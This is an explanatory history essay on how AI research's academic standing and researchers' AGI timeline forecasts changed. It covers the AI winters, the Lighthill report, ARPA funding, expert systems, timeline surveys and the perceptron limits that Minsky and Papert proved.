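# How the academic standing of AI research and researchers' timeline expectations have changed

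## What is meant by AI research, academic standing and timelines

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the part of computer science concerned with getting machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or recognising a face. The field has had its name since 1955, and for most of that time its researchers worked mainly in university computer science departments. Their reputation among other academics has risen and fallen, and so has the reputation of the founders' original aim, a machine with the full range of human abilities. Researchers have given widely different dates for when someone would build one.

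The academic standing of a line of work is how far universities accept it. Standing shows in funding, posts, teaching, publication and prizes, and also, less measurably, in what researchers can say without losing credibility. A timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Popular accounts often combine the two in a simple story in which AI was a marginal subject until deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and each technical success made researchers bring their forecasts forward. Checking either part of this story requires first distinguishing the several things called AI.

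### Rules, networks, search and scale

Symbolic AI means programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules that people have written. Tax-return software, for example, follows rules such as "if the taxpayer has a child and earns less than a certain amount, subtract the credit." Anybody who doubts the result can look up which rule produced it. Rules are harder to write for less orderly subjects, such as language. *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), recalls two sentences that circulated in the field: "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana." To parse both correctly by rule, a program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't, and somebody would have to write down an enormous number of facts like that.

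A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, in which a training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections. This approach is also called connectionism. For example, a neural network can read the amount on a cheque. Each pixel of a handwritten 7 supplies a number to the network. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of the connections, and passes on a result. Ten output units, one per digit, produce scores. If the unit for 7 scores too low, the procedure slightly adjusts the strengths to raise its score. After enough examples, the network can read digits in images that were not among its examples, although nobody has written a rule for what a 7 looks like. Bell Labs developed such a system, and commercial cheque readers were using it by 1996.

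Search means finding a good action by examining many possible sequences of actions and their results. A satellite navigation device searches roads by listing the junctions that can be reached from each junction, then the ones after those. If every junction offers three ways on, ten junctions already give 59,049 routes, so the program needs a rule of thumb for dropping unpromising ones. A* (pronounced "A star"), which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968 to steer a robot called Shakey, ranks each partial route by the distance covered plus an estimate of the distance left, and extends the best one first. Search also works for proofs and board games. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* describes an early theorem-proving program, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, that treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences of logical steps.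 Search can be combined with either of the other approaches, since both rules and trained networks can guide the choice of branch.

Scaling means improving a learning system mainly by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, such as connection strengths), more data and more computation. Word suggestions on a phone keyboard are a simple example. In its simplest form, the program counts which words follow which, and offers "York" after "New". Its guesses are poor when it has only a few pages to count from and much better when it has millions, even though it is given no rules of grammar. IBM's speech-recognition group used this approach from the 1970s. Its richest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case.

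Most histories of AI begin in the summer of 1956, when a small group met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) had proposed a two-month study by ten men. Symbolic AI came to dominate the field. In the 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. The best known, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other firms could afford that. The market collapsed, and an AI winter followed, a period of reduced funding and interest (historians dispute whether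 there had already been one in the 1970s). By the 1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, neither symbolic AI nor neural networks was academically fashionable. The revival is usually dated to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, easily won a contest in labelling photographs. General-purpose language models followed. These are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and people can use them for many different tasks. ChatGPT brought them to the public in November 2022.

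### Three reputations under one name

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal combined AI as a field, neural networks as an approach within it, and general intelligence as its aim. It rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. "Neuron nets" were the third of its seven topics, and Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, had written his doctoral thesis on them. The field, the approach and the aim later diverged, so a claim that "AI" was in or out of favour at some date may be true of one and false of another.

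The clearest case is the 1970s, when AI grew while neural networks nearly vanished from it, so judging the whole field by neural networks would wrongly suggest that it shrank. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, cites as evidence of growth the membership of ACM's special interest group on AI, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Joining an interest group is a weak sign of esteem, and many members worked in other subjects, but a shrinking field is unlikely to have produced those numbers. The most widely adopted AI textbook of the time, published in 1977 by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, even though Winston specialised in learning and vision. Other researchers had cited connectionist work more than symbolic work in the 1950s and early 1960s, but cited it much less in the 1970s and 1980s. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières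 (2018) write in *Neurons spike back* that the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists.

Around 2010, interest in neural networks was reviving, but the people working on them often preferred to call their subject machine learning, partly because "artificial intelligence" still carried the stigma of the AI winter. Their own conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, had started in 1987 and during the 2010s grew much larger than the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

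The goal of general intelligence has its own history. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* finds that the dream of humanlike machines disappeared from the textbooks after the early predictions became an embarrassment. On the opening page of his textbook, Winston promised to make computers more useful and to explain the principles of intelligence, much more modest aims than Dartmouth's. Yet the field's membership was growing, and it soon had a secure place in the curriculum. Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained in 1991 that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." The retreat from that goal quite possibly helped the field's standing, since a department can more easily defend a course on planning algorithms than a promise to build a mind, but the textbooks alone aren't enough to prove this.

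### What a forecast is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined, is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, but more precise definitions disagree. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Early descriptions of that goal included physical tasks. In 1970, Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell notes that when robots kept struggling to handle objects, the common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept only what a person could do at a computer.

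OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed several levels of AGI. By their scale, ChatGPT had already reached the lowest level, "emerging AGI", in 2023, because it matched an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Some scientists reject the concept. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that even people have no general intelligence, only different abilities that sometimes interfere with each other. If she is right, a forecast of AGI can't be judged right or wrong until someone replaces the term with a list of tasks.

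The surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They define full automation of labour as the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines, and exclude jobs for which being human is a qualification, such as serving on a jury.

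*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey in which different subsets of AI researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and when they would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). The combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. The HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the labour question did not, and the labour question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Whatever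 the cause, the year in a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" can change by 69 years depending on which question is used.

Comparing different surveys is harder still. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects the wordings that pollsters used for something like human-level AI. One group asked about passing the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in written conversation. Another asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Most" is easier to meet than "every", and "as well as a typical human" is easier than "better and more cheaply", so a later survey may produce later dates just because it asked about something harder to achieve.

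The number that these surveys usually report is the 50% year, the year by which a person or group gives an even chance that AI will have reached the stated level. It is not a date by which anyone is confident. For a group, it also depends on how the pollster combines the answers. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, each one pairing a year with a probability, and fitted a smooth curve through them, *F*ᵢ(*t*), which gives respondent *i*'s probability that the thing has become feasible by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *N* respondents:

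*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

The group's 50% year is the year *t* at which the averaged curve *F*(*t*) reaches one half. Many older surveys instead took the median of the respondents' own 50% years, which can give a different result. Suppose three researchers put the chance of success by 2040 at 60%, 50% and zero. The median of their 50% years is 2040, but their average probability for 2040 is only about 37%, so the averaged curve reaches one half later.

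### What the evidence can bear

Institutional records count grants, members, courses, papers and posts. They are the best protection against accepting an account because it makes a good story, but they depend on what people chose to call AI. The American defence research agency ARPA classed its 1970s speech-recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not think of its own speech work that way. We also cannot tell from a count of members or grants whether colleagues in other fields took AI seriously.

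We need recollections to learn what it felt like to work on an unpopular idea, but later success colours them. Researchers whose approach won have reason to remember the scorn, and those whose approach lost may never be interviewed. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the dispute over early neural networks, argues that its official history grew out of the victory of symbolic AI, and that people rewrote that history when the networks revived in the late 1980s. Researchers at the few rich American laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs. Those laboratories felt cuts in defence money most, so it is easy to mistake their hard years for everyone's.

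Surveys record what researchers say they believe before anyone knows the outcome, so they are a better guide than memory to what researchers expected. Those beliefs may still be inaccurate, and Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. Results also depend on who answers. People at a conference on AGI have mostly chosen to work on it or worry about it, and probably expect it sooner than other researchers do.

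We can judge a forecast's accuracy only after its date has passed. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years", and by 1985 he was clearly wrong. Few forecasts are that clear, and the ones people still quote are not a fair sample, because people repeat bold failures more often than cautious guesses. The 67 computer scientists Donald Michie polled in 1972 were more cautious, with a median estimate that adult human-level intelligence was fifty years away.

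## Funding, membership and teaching records before 2012

Most popular histories describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from about 1987 to 1993. Their evidence is mainly about funding from a handful of government bodies in the United States and Britain. They usually trace the first winter to an American report on machine translation, a British report on AI, and a change in what the Pentagon's research agency could fund. The second followed the collapse of the market for expert systems. But membership, prizes and recommended courses are also measures of standing, and in the same years they often moved in a different direction from funding.

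### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Defense and the CIA on machine translation of foreign languages. Hutchins (1996) counts 34 pages in ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), plus another 90 of appendices, and remarks that people often forget or misunderstand the contents. Though brief, the report did a lot of damage to machine translation. *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, a notice published in Communications of the ACM at the time, said that the technology was only twelve years old and that bad publicity had made its future uncertain.

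Accounts differ on how suddenly funding for machine translation ended. In *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the linguist Winfred Lehmann blames the ALPAC committee's recommendations for an abrupt end. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had grown more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had already cut their spending. Nelson was writing soon after the committee published, so the decline was probably gradual, with ALPAC ending support that sponsors were already withdrawing.

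This is weak evidence of a winter for AI as a whole, because translation was only one application and it lost its funding in the mid-1960s, a period known in the same histories as AI's golden age. The report mattered most to AI six years later, when a British mathematician used it as his most notorious example of disappointment.

### The Lighthill report

Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, asked James Lighthill for a report on AI. Lighthill was the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids, and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. His introduction to the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) gives the official reason for choosing him. The Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, from several disciplines, and its chairman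 wanted an outsider's general view to set beside the specialists' advice. John McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, described the purpose similarly in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, saying that the Council needed help deciding which requests to support.

A large Council grant had helped to set up the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh, which Donald Michie directed. By the early 1970s, as Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes*, the Council was worried that the work wasn't delivering, and both Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, concludes from Lighthill's papers that the Council gave Lighthill's "apparently independent" report a preliminary steer. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM* and states that the Council commissioned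 the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's claim is more cautious, and Lighthill could have been steered and still believed everything he wrote. But it is hard to dismiss the idea that the report was partly aimed at Michie's laboratory, because in a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill defended it partly on the ground that it had let Edinburgh's AI work go on well while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

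Lighthill spent about two months on the survey and finished it in July 1972. He divided AI into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters or work out a chemical's structure from laboratory data.
- Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system, where a researcher might build a model of part of the visual cortex and compare it with experiments.
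- Category B was a "bridge" between the two, which he identified with building robots. A typical example was a program that stacked coloured blocks on a table, which replaced no human worker and wasn't a model of any particular brain, but which might teach something to people doing A or C.

Lighthill found respectable work in A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for. Automation had to compete with ordinary engineering, which was doing very well. His example was an aircraft landing system, built with conventional control technology, that had satisfied the Air Registration Board that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He was much harsher about B. He thought the general cause of failure was the combinatorial explosion, in which the possible routes a search program faces multiply. Programs that reasoned from general principles had too many possibilities to search,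 and the successful ones relied on a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He singled out DENDRAL, the program for chemical structures, as an excellent case. Although his report is remembered for ending British AI, he had identified the approach that would bring the field its next boom, since DENDRAL was the first expert system.

The argument threatened AI's academic standing more than its grants. If B had no good justification, nothing linked A and C, and Lighthill thought they could then have separate funding and departments, with automation going to computer science and control engineering and brain modelling to biology and psychology. He doubted "whether the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research" was valid. The field's most ambitious aim further weakened its standing. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence might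 be possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he treated such letters as a reason to compare earlier predictions with performance.

Scientists close to the subject were divided over Lighthill's report. The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill, as did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a former professor of theoretical chemistry who had moved to Edinburgh to work in Michie's department. Longuet-Higgins saw AI as a tool for understanding the mind, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for that work. Michie objected strongly, and was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. McCarthy objected to Lighthill's three categories. He wrote that if anyone took them seriously, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

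In Britain, funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the Lighthill report, according to Bushell. An unsigned overview at the front of the online copy of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence among the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. It adds that research continued, and that the next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982. Neither account gives a figure for the lost grants. Edinburgh's department might have survived the report in better shape if it had been less quarrelsome. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had done much of the administrative work, left in 1970. His colleagues then quarrelled over who should do it and over access to the computers, and the university was considering splitting the department. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, says that other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented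 a group that did mostly research and got a lot of publicity.

### What ARPA stopped paying for

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the main sponsor of AI in the 1960s and reportedly spent more on it than everyone else combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and the agency asked for neither competitive review nor specific results. In 1973 Congress, fearing that the military had too much power over university research, prohibited ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA became DARPA (the D stands for Defense), and the NSF took on more of the responsibility for basic research. Haigh, who gives this account in Communications of the ACM, regards it as part of a general change in American science funding that affected many subjects besides AI.

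The researchers who lost the funding remembered the cuts differently. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that researchers had brought the cuts on themselves by promising ARPA far more than they delivered. They felt unable to promise less in each new proposal than in the last, so they promised more. In his account, ARPA eventually decided to teach some of them a lesson, and contracts worth two million dollars a year shrank "to almost nothing". Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind DENDRAL, called it the "end of Eden". Other academics had complained about the promises much earlier. When Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published their forecasts in an operations research journal in 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that they were "not scientific writing".

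If Congress's rule was the cause, a laboratory could lose its contract without anyone thinking less of AI, whereas if Moravec was right, AI had lost standing because its sponsors no longer believed what researchers told them. Probably both happened, but Moravec's figures are one person's memory, in a book from 1993, and a proper test would need the agency's annual spending by subject. The loss of funding itself seems clear enough. For example, ARPA's money for the Shakey robot ran out, and Peter Hart, who had helped to invent the A* search method for it, moved into expert systems.

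### The case against a winter in the 1970s

Haigh argues that the AI community as a whole had no winter in the 1970s, and his best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's AI interest group. Membership roughly doubled in the four years before 1973, growing about 19% a year, and nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, growing about 23% a year. Growth therefore sped up slightly during the supposed worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

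He also notes that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In Google's collection of English-language books, mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. In 1979 the AI community founded its own national association, partly because an interest group needed the ACM's approval for its budgets and publications.

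SIGART's membership grew much faster than the ACM's, but only about as fast as the supply of new computer scientists. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, which is growth of about 20% a year. Measured against degrees, AI therefore seems to have held its share of a growing subject.

But membership measures interest, since anyone who paid for a subscription could join without approval from the NSF or DARPA. A few years later the group's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with a few workers each, and a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. The small sites and the people in other fields could grow in number while the major sites lost their contracts. Haigh accepts this and allows that the visible sites may have suffered, so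 his account and Moravec's are mostly about different people.

Four of the first ten recipients of the ACM's Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, worked in AI. They were Marvin Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon. After Newell and Simon shared the 1975 award, no one won for AI for another 19 years. Nine people won in that period for theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of algorithms. Haigh thinks that theory replaced AI as the most intellectually prestigious part of computer science and gave the discipline a kind of mathematical respectability. AI lost this academic standing during a period of growth, and the loss had little to do with Lighthill or Congress.

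### The expert-systems boom and its end

Feigenbaum's new way to raise money was to warn of Japanese competition. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan for new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised it in an invited speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book on the Japanese threat. Garvey points out that the project was organised around basic research and planned no commercial products, so it was unlikely to take over the world economy. The warning still worked, and within months DARPA had launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme. When asked later, Feigenbaum said the book had "a huge influence" in getting the American programme started. Europe followed with ESPRIT ($1.5 billion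 over five years) and Britain with the Alvey programme ($500 million).

These sums overstate what AI researchers received, since the programmes also paid for work such as microelectronics and faster hardware. AI also attracted private money, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

The best-known warning came at the height of the boom, during a panel at the American AI association's 1984 annual meeting in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. John McDermott, who had designed XCON for DEC, was also on the panel.

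Drew McDermott then described a worst case for the next five years. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses when its driverless vehicles fail to move, the Fifth Generation project makes no progress, every start-up fails, and the large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. He noted that some people were already calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were debating. He presented the scenario as unlikely, though people often quote the passage as a prediction.

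DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned its computing research towards numerical supercomputing. Budget cuts under Reagan contributed to the change, although the speech-recognition work was going well. The makers of special AI workstations lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines. Companies selling expert-system software found that customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge about their own business, and adding that knowledge was the expensive part.

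Haigh uses three measures to gauge the size of the slump in his columns for Communications of the ACM. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, bottomed out around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books had dropped to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still falling. After Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won the Turing Award in 1994, nobody in AI won it from 1995 to 2010.

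The attendance figures are the most convincing, because attending took time and money. But by 1984 the American conference was beginning to feel like a trade show, and some of those who later stopped coming must have been salesmen and corporate buyers rather than researchers. Enthusiasm for expert systems also inflated the 1980s peak in the book figures, so a fall of two-thirds from that peak doesn't show that AI ended up lower than before the boom.

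The prize record is much weaker evidence of AI winters than it looks. The earlier gap, from 1976 to 1993, was longer, and it covers both the steady growth of the 1970s and the entire expert-systems boom. Dating winters by Turing Awards would make nearly all of 1976 to 2010 a winter. Awards also come long after the work they recognize. Judea Pearl of the University of California ended the second gap in 2011 with an award for work on reasoning with probabilities, but his main book on it had appeared in 1988. He did the work during the supposed bad years, and leading AI researchers had taken up his methods within a few years of the book.

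### What universities went on teaching

Since 1968 the ACM has published model curricula, which recommend what a computer science degree should contain. The first described 22 undergraduate courses, including "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming". The ACM made this an advanced option and recommended it only to master's students and to undergraduates concentrating on theory. It acknowledged that the course would be "essentially descriptive" and suggested that the lecturer might simply survey various cases of accomplishment.

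The 1978 version kept AI as an elective but specified topics for it, such as search and knowledge representation, and put the AI programming language LISP into a compulsory course. In 1988 an ACM task force under Peter Denning named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. The 1991 curriculum, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, made it one of ten subject areas for every student and gave it nine lecture hours, the same as databases.

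AI thus entered the core of the degree just as its commercial market was collapsing. This may partly reflect a delay, since the task force was probably reacting to the importance AI had gained during the boom. Its guidelines were also only recommendations, and Haigh suspects that middle-ranking universities followed them most closely, while Stanford and MIT designed their own courses. But if the bust had badly damaged AI's reputation among computer scientists, the task force could easily have dropped AI in 1991 instead of making it compulsory.

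Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that he has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that large numbers of established AI professors left for other areas. In the early 1990s, his own university, Manchester, had four AI lecturers and a group of postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students. This example covers only one department, and a lack of evidence of departures is weaker than counts of posts would be. Younger researchers were more exposed, because grants became harder to get and this reduced the number of places for graduate students and postdocs. New PhDs, who lacked the tenure that let professors wait for fashions to change, generally had to find a more active subject.

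### Did researchers avoid the name?

Renaming was the last item in McDermott's scenario, and later accounts often state as fact that it happened. Senator writes that in AI winters research proposals avoid the term "AI" and use words such as "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization". Haigh mentions neural-network researchers who preferred to say "machine learning" and groups inside companies that carried on under other names. The automation of rules was called "expert systems" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s.

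The claim is plausible, and both men know the field well. But neither cites a proposal, letter or interview in which a researcher says they dropped the words to protect a grant. The nearest thing to a first-hand case is the older one of Longuet-Higgins, who preferred to be called a cognitive scientist. His papers leave little doubt that this was because he thought AI was worth pursuing as a way of studying the mind. It would be wrong to count him as hiding from a stigma, since a researcher can have honest reasons for changing labels.

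Senator's counts of paper titles give a rough measure of how use of the label "expert system" changed. From 1989 the American association ran a separate conference for AI applications in actual use. In its first three years, 21 of 73 papers (29%) had "expert" in the title. Over the next five years, 16 of 86 (19%) did. The decline was uneven, with one such title in 1992 and five in 1993, and the underlying techniques were changing too. Expert systems disappeared from paper titles at the main research conference.

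Not everyone avoided the name "artificial intelligence". MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory still had its name when Rodney Brooks took it over in 1997. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and it quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. People had also started looking for safer words before the winter, often promoting "expert systems" in the 1980s as a less controversial alternative to AI. The name was probably a liability with investors and some funders but quite usable in teaching. Finding out how common the avoidance was would require comparing the proposals that the same groups wrote before and after 1987.

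### Countries outside the usual story

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Haigh, citing a 2018 article by Y. Shin, writes in Communications of the ACM that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when American companies were closing their AI groups. He gives no totals, but he expects historians to revise the story once they look beyond Britain and America. Japan's funding for its Fifth Generation project also lasted into the early 1990s, if it ran to schedule. Two countries are too few to establish a world trend, but they cast doubt on "the AI winter" as a name for what happened everywhere.

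### What the bust suggests about the present boom

Senator uses the expert-systems bust to think about large language models. He distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, expectations fail and research funding disappears. In realism, the boom fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He classes expert systems as disillusionment, hopes for realism with large language models, and doesn't rule out explosion.

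He advises researchers to be careful about their claims, to expect AI to be most useful as one component of a larger system, and to start from a customer's problem. His history best supports the second piece of advice, because rule-based processing survived the bust as a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies, where few users would have thought of it as AI. The first is harder to follow than it sounds, since the boom continued after McDermott's panel gave much the same warning at the field's annual meeting.

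A forecast based on this comparison relies on a single bust, and the current boom is much larger. Senator cites $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, compared with $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. The number of papers with large language models in their titles at the main American conference rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025. A bigger boom could lead to a bigger fall, or it could be bigger because the technology works better, and we can't tell which from the 1980s.

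### What "marginal" can mean

Around 1970 AI was marginal in teaching, an optional course for a minority of students, while its leaders were winning computer science's highest prize and ARPA's most generous contracts. By the 1990s every student was supposed to learn some AI, but the prize committees passed it over and investors had lost interest. AI in the 1990s and 2000s can fairly be called marginal in the sense that it was short of money, publicity and prizes, but it still had a place in universities, which taught it and employed people to do so. AI's place in the core curriculum is not evidence that neural networks were well regarded, since the leading textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s left them out or gave them only a couple of dismissive sentences.

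## Neural-network researchers outside mainstream AI

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was about as prominent as the men now remembered as the founders of AI. At Cornell, with US Navy funding, he built the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising images. Two of the three best-known neural-network groups had already moved on to other work by the time Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* (1969), the book usually given as the reason AI researchers later neglected such networks. Minsky and Papert proved something narrower than the claim many histories attribute to them, that neural networks could not work.

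### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron took its input from a 20-by-20 grid of photocells. Fixed wires connected the photocells to 512 "association units", each of which could receive up to 40 of the 400 signals. Adjustable connections linked the association units to eight output units. Researchers call this a single-layer perceptron because it has only one layer of adjustable connections.

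An output unit fires if its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection (its weight), add up to more than a threshold. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights would do a task, his training procedure would find one after a finite number of adjustments. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be true, and he began to ask which tasks have no such set of weights.

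The smallest is exclusive-or, where the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the threshold *θ*. The unit fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*, so the four cases require the following:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
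| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

The top row requires *θ* to be zero or more, so 2*θ* is at least *θ*. Adding the two middle rows gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*, which contradicts the bottom row. No weights and threshold fit all four cases, so longer training can't help.

Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. Researchers call these hidden units. Let *h*₁ fire when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, so that it detects at least one input, and let *h*₂ fire when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, so that it detects both. The output unit fires when *h*₁ − *h*₂ > 0.5:

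| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), neural-network researchers knew about this remedy by 1961. A person can choose the weights by hand, as here, but researchers in the 1960s had no reliable procedure for finding them from examples. When the output is wrong, such a procedure has to work out which hidden unit caused the error. If a unit can only be on or off, its output doesn't show whether a slightly larger weight would have helped.

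Exclusive-or is the two-input case of parity, the task of deciding whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. Minsky and Papert classified perceptrons by the largest number of image points that any one association unit takes input from. They wanted this number to stay small because the machine's appeal was that it combined many simple local observations. They proved that for parity, at least one unit must take input from the entire image. For connectedness, the task of deciding whether all the lit points form one object, the number also grows with the image. On a 100-by-100 grid, some units would need input from many hundreds of points.

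They also considered perceptrons whose association units each see only a small disc of the image, and the argument again relies on exclusive-or. A long figure can be in two pieces such that a small change at either end joins them, but changing both ends separates them again. No association unit can see both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add. If each change alone has to push the total above the threshold, both together push it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly reports a connected figure.

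Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both tasks easily. They proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers, but offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, for example. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants a machine that works. Bernard Widrow of Stanford thought the proofs irrelevant because his group had been working with much more complicated networks. But the group hadn't found a satisfactory way to train them, and had turned to adaptive filters and antennas in the mid-1960s.

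### How the proof came to count against the whole approach

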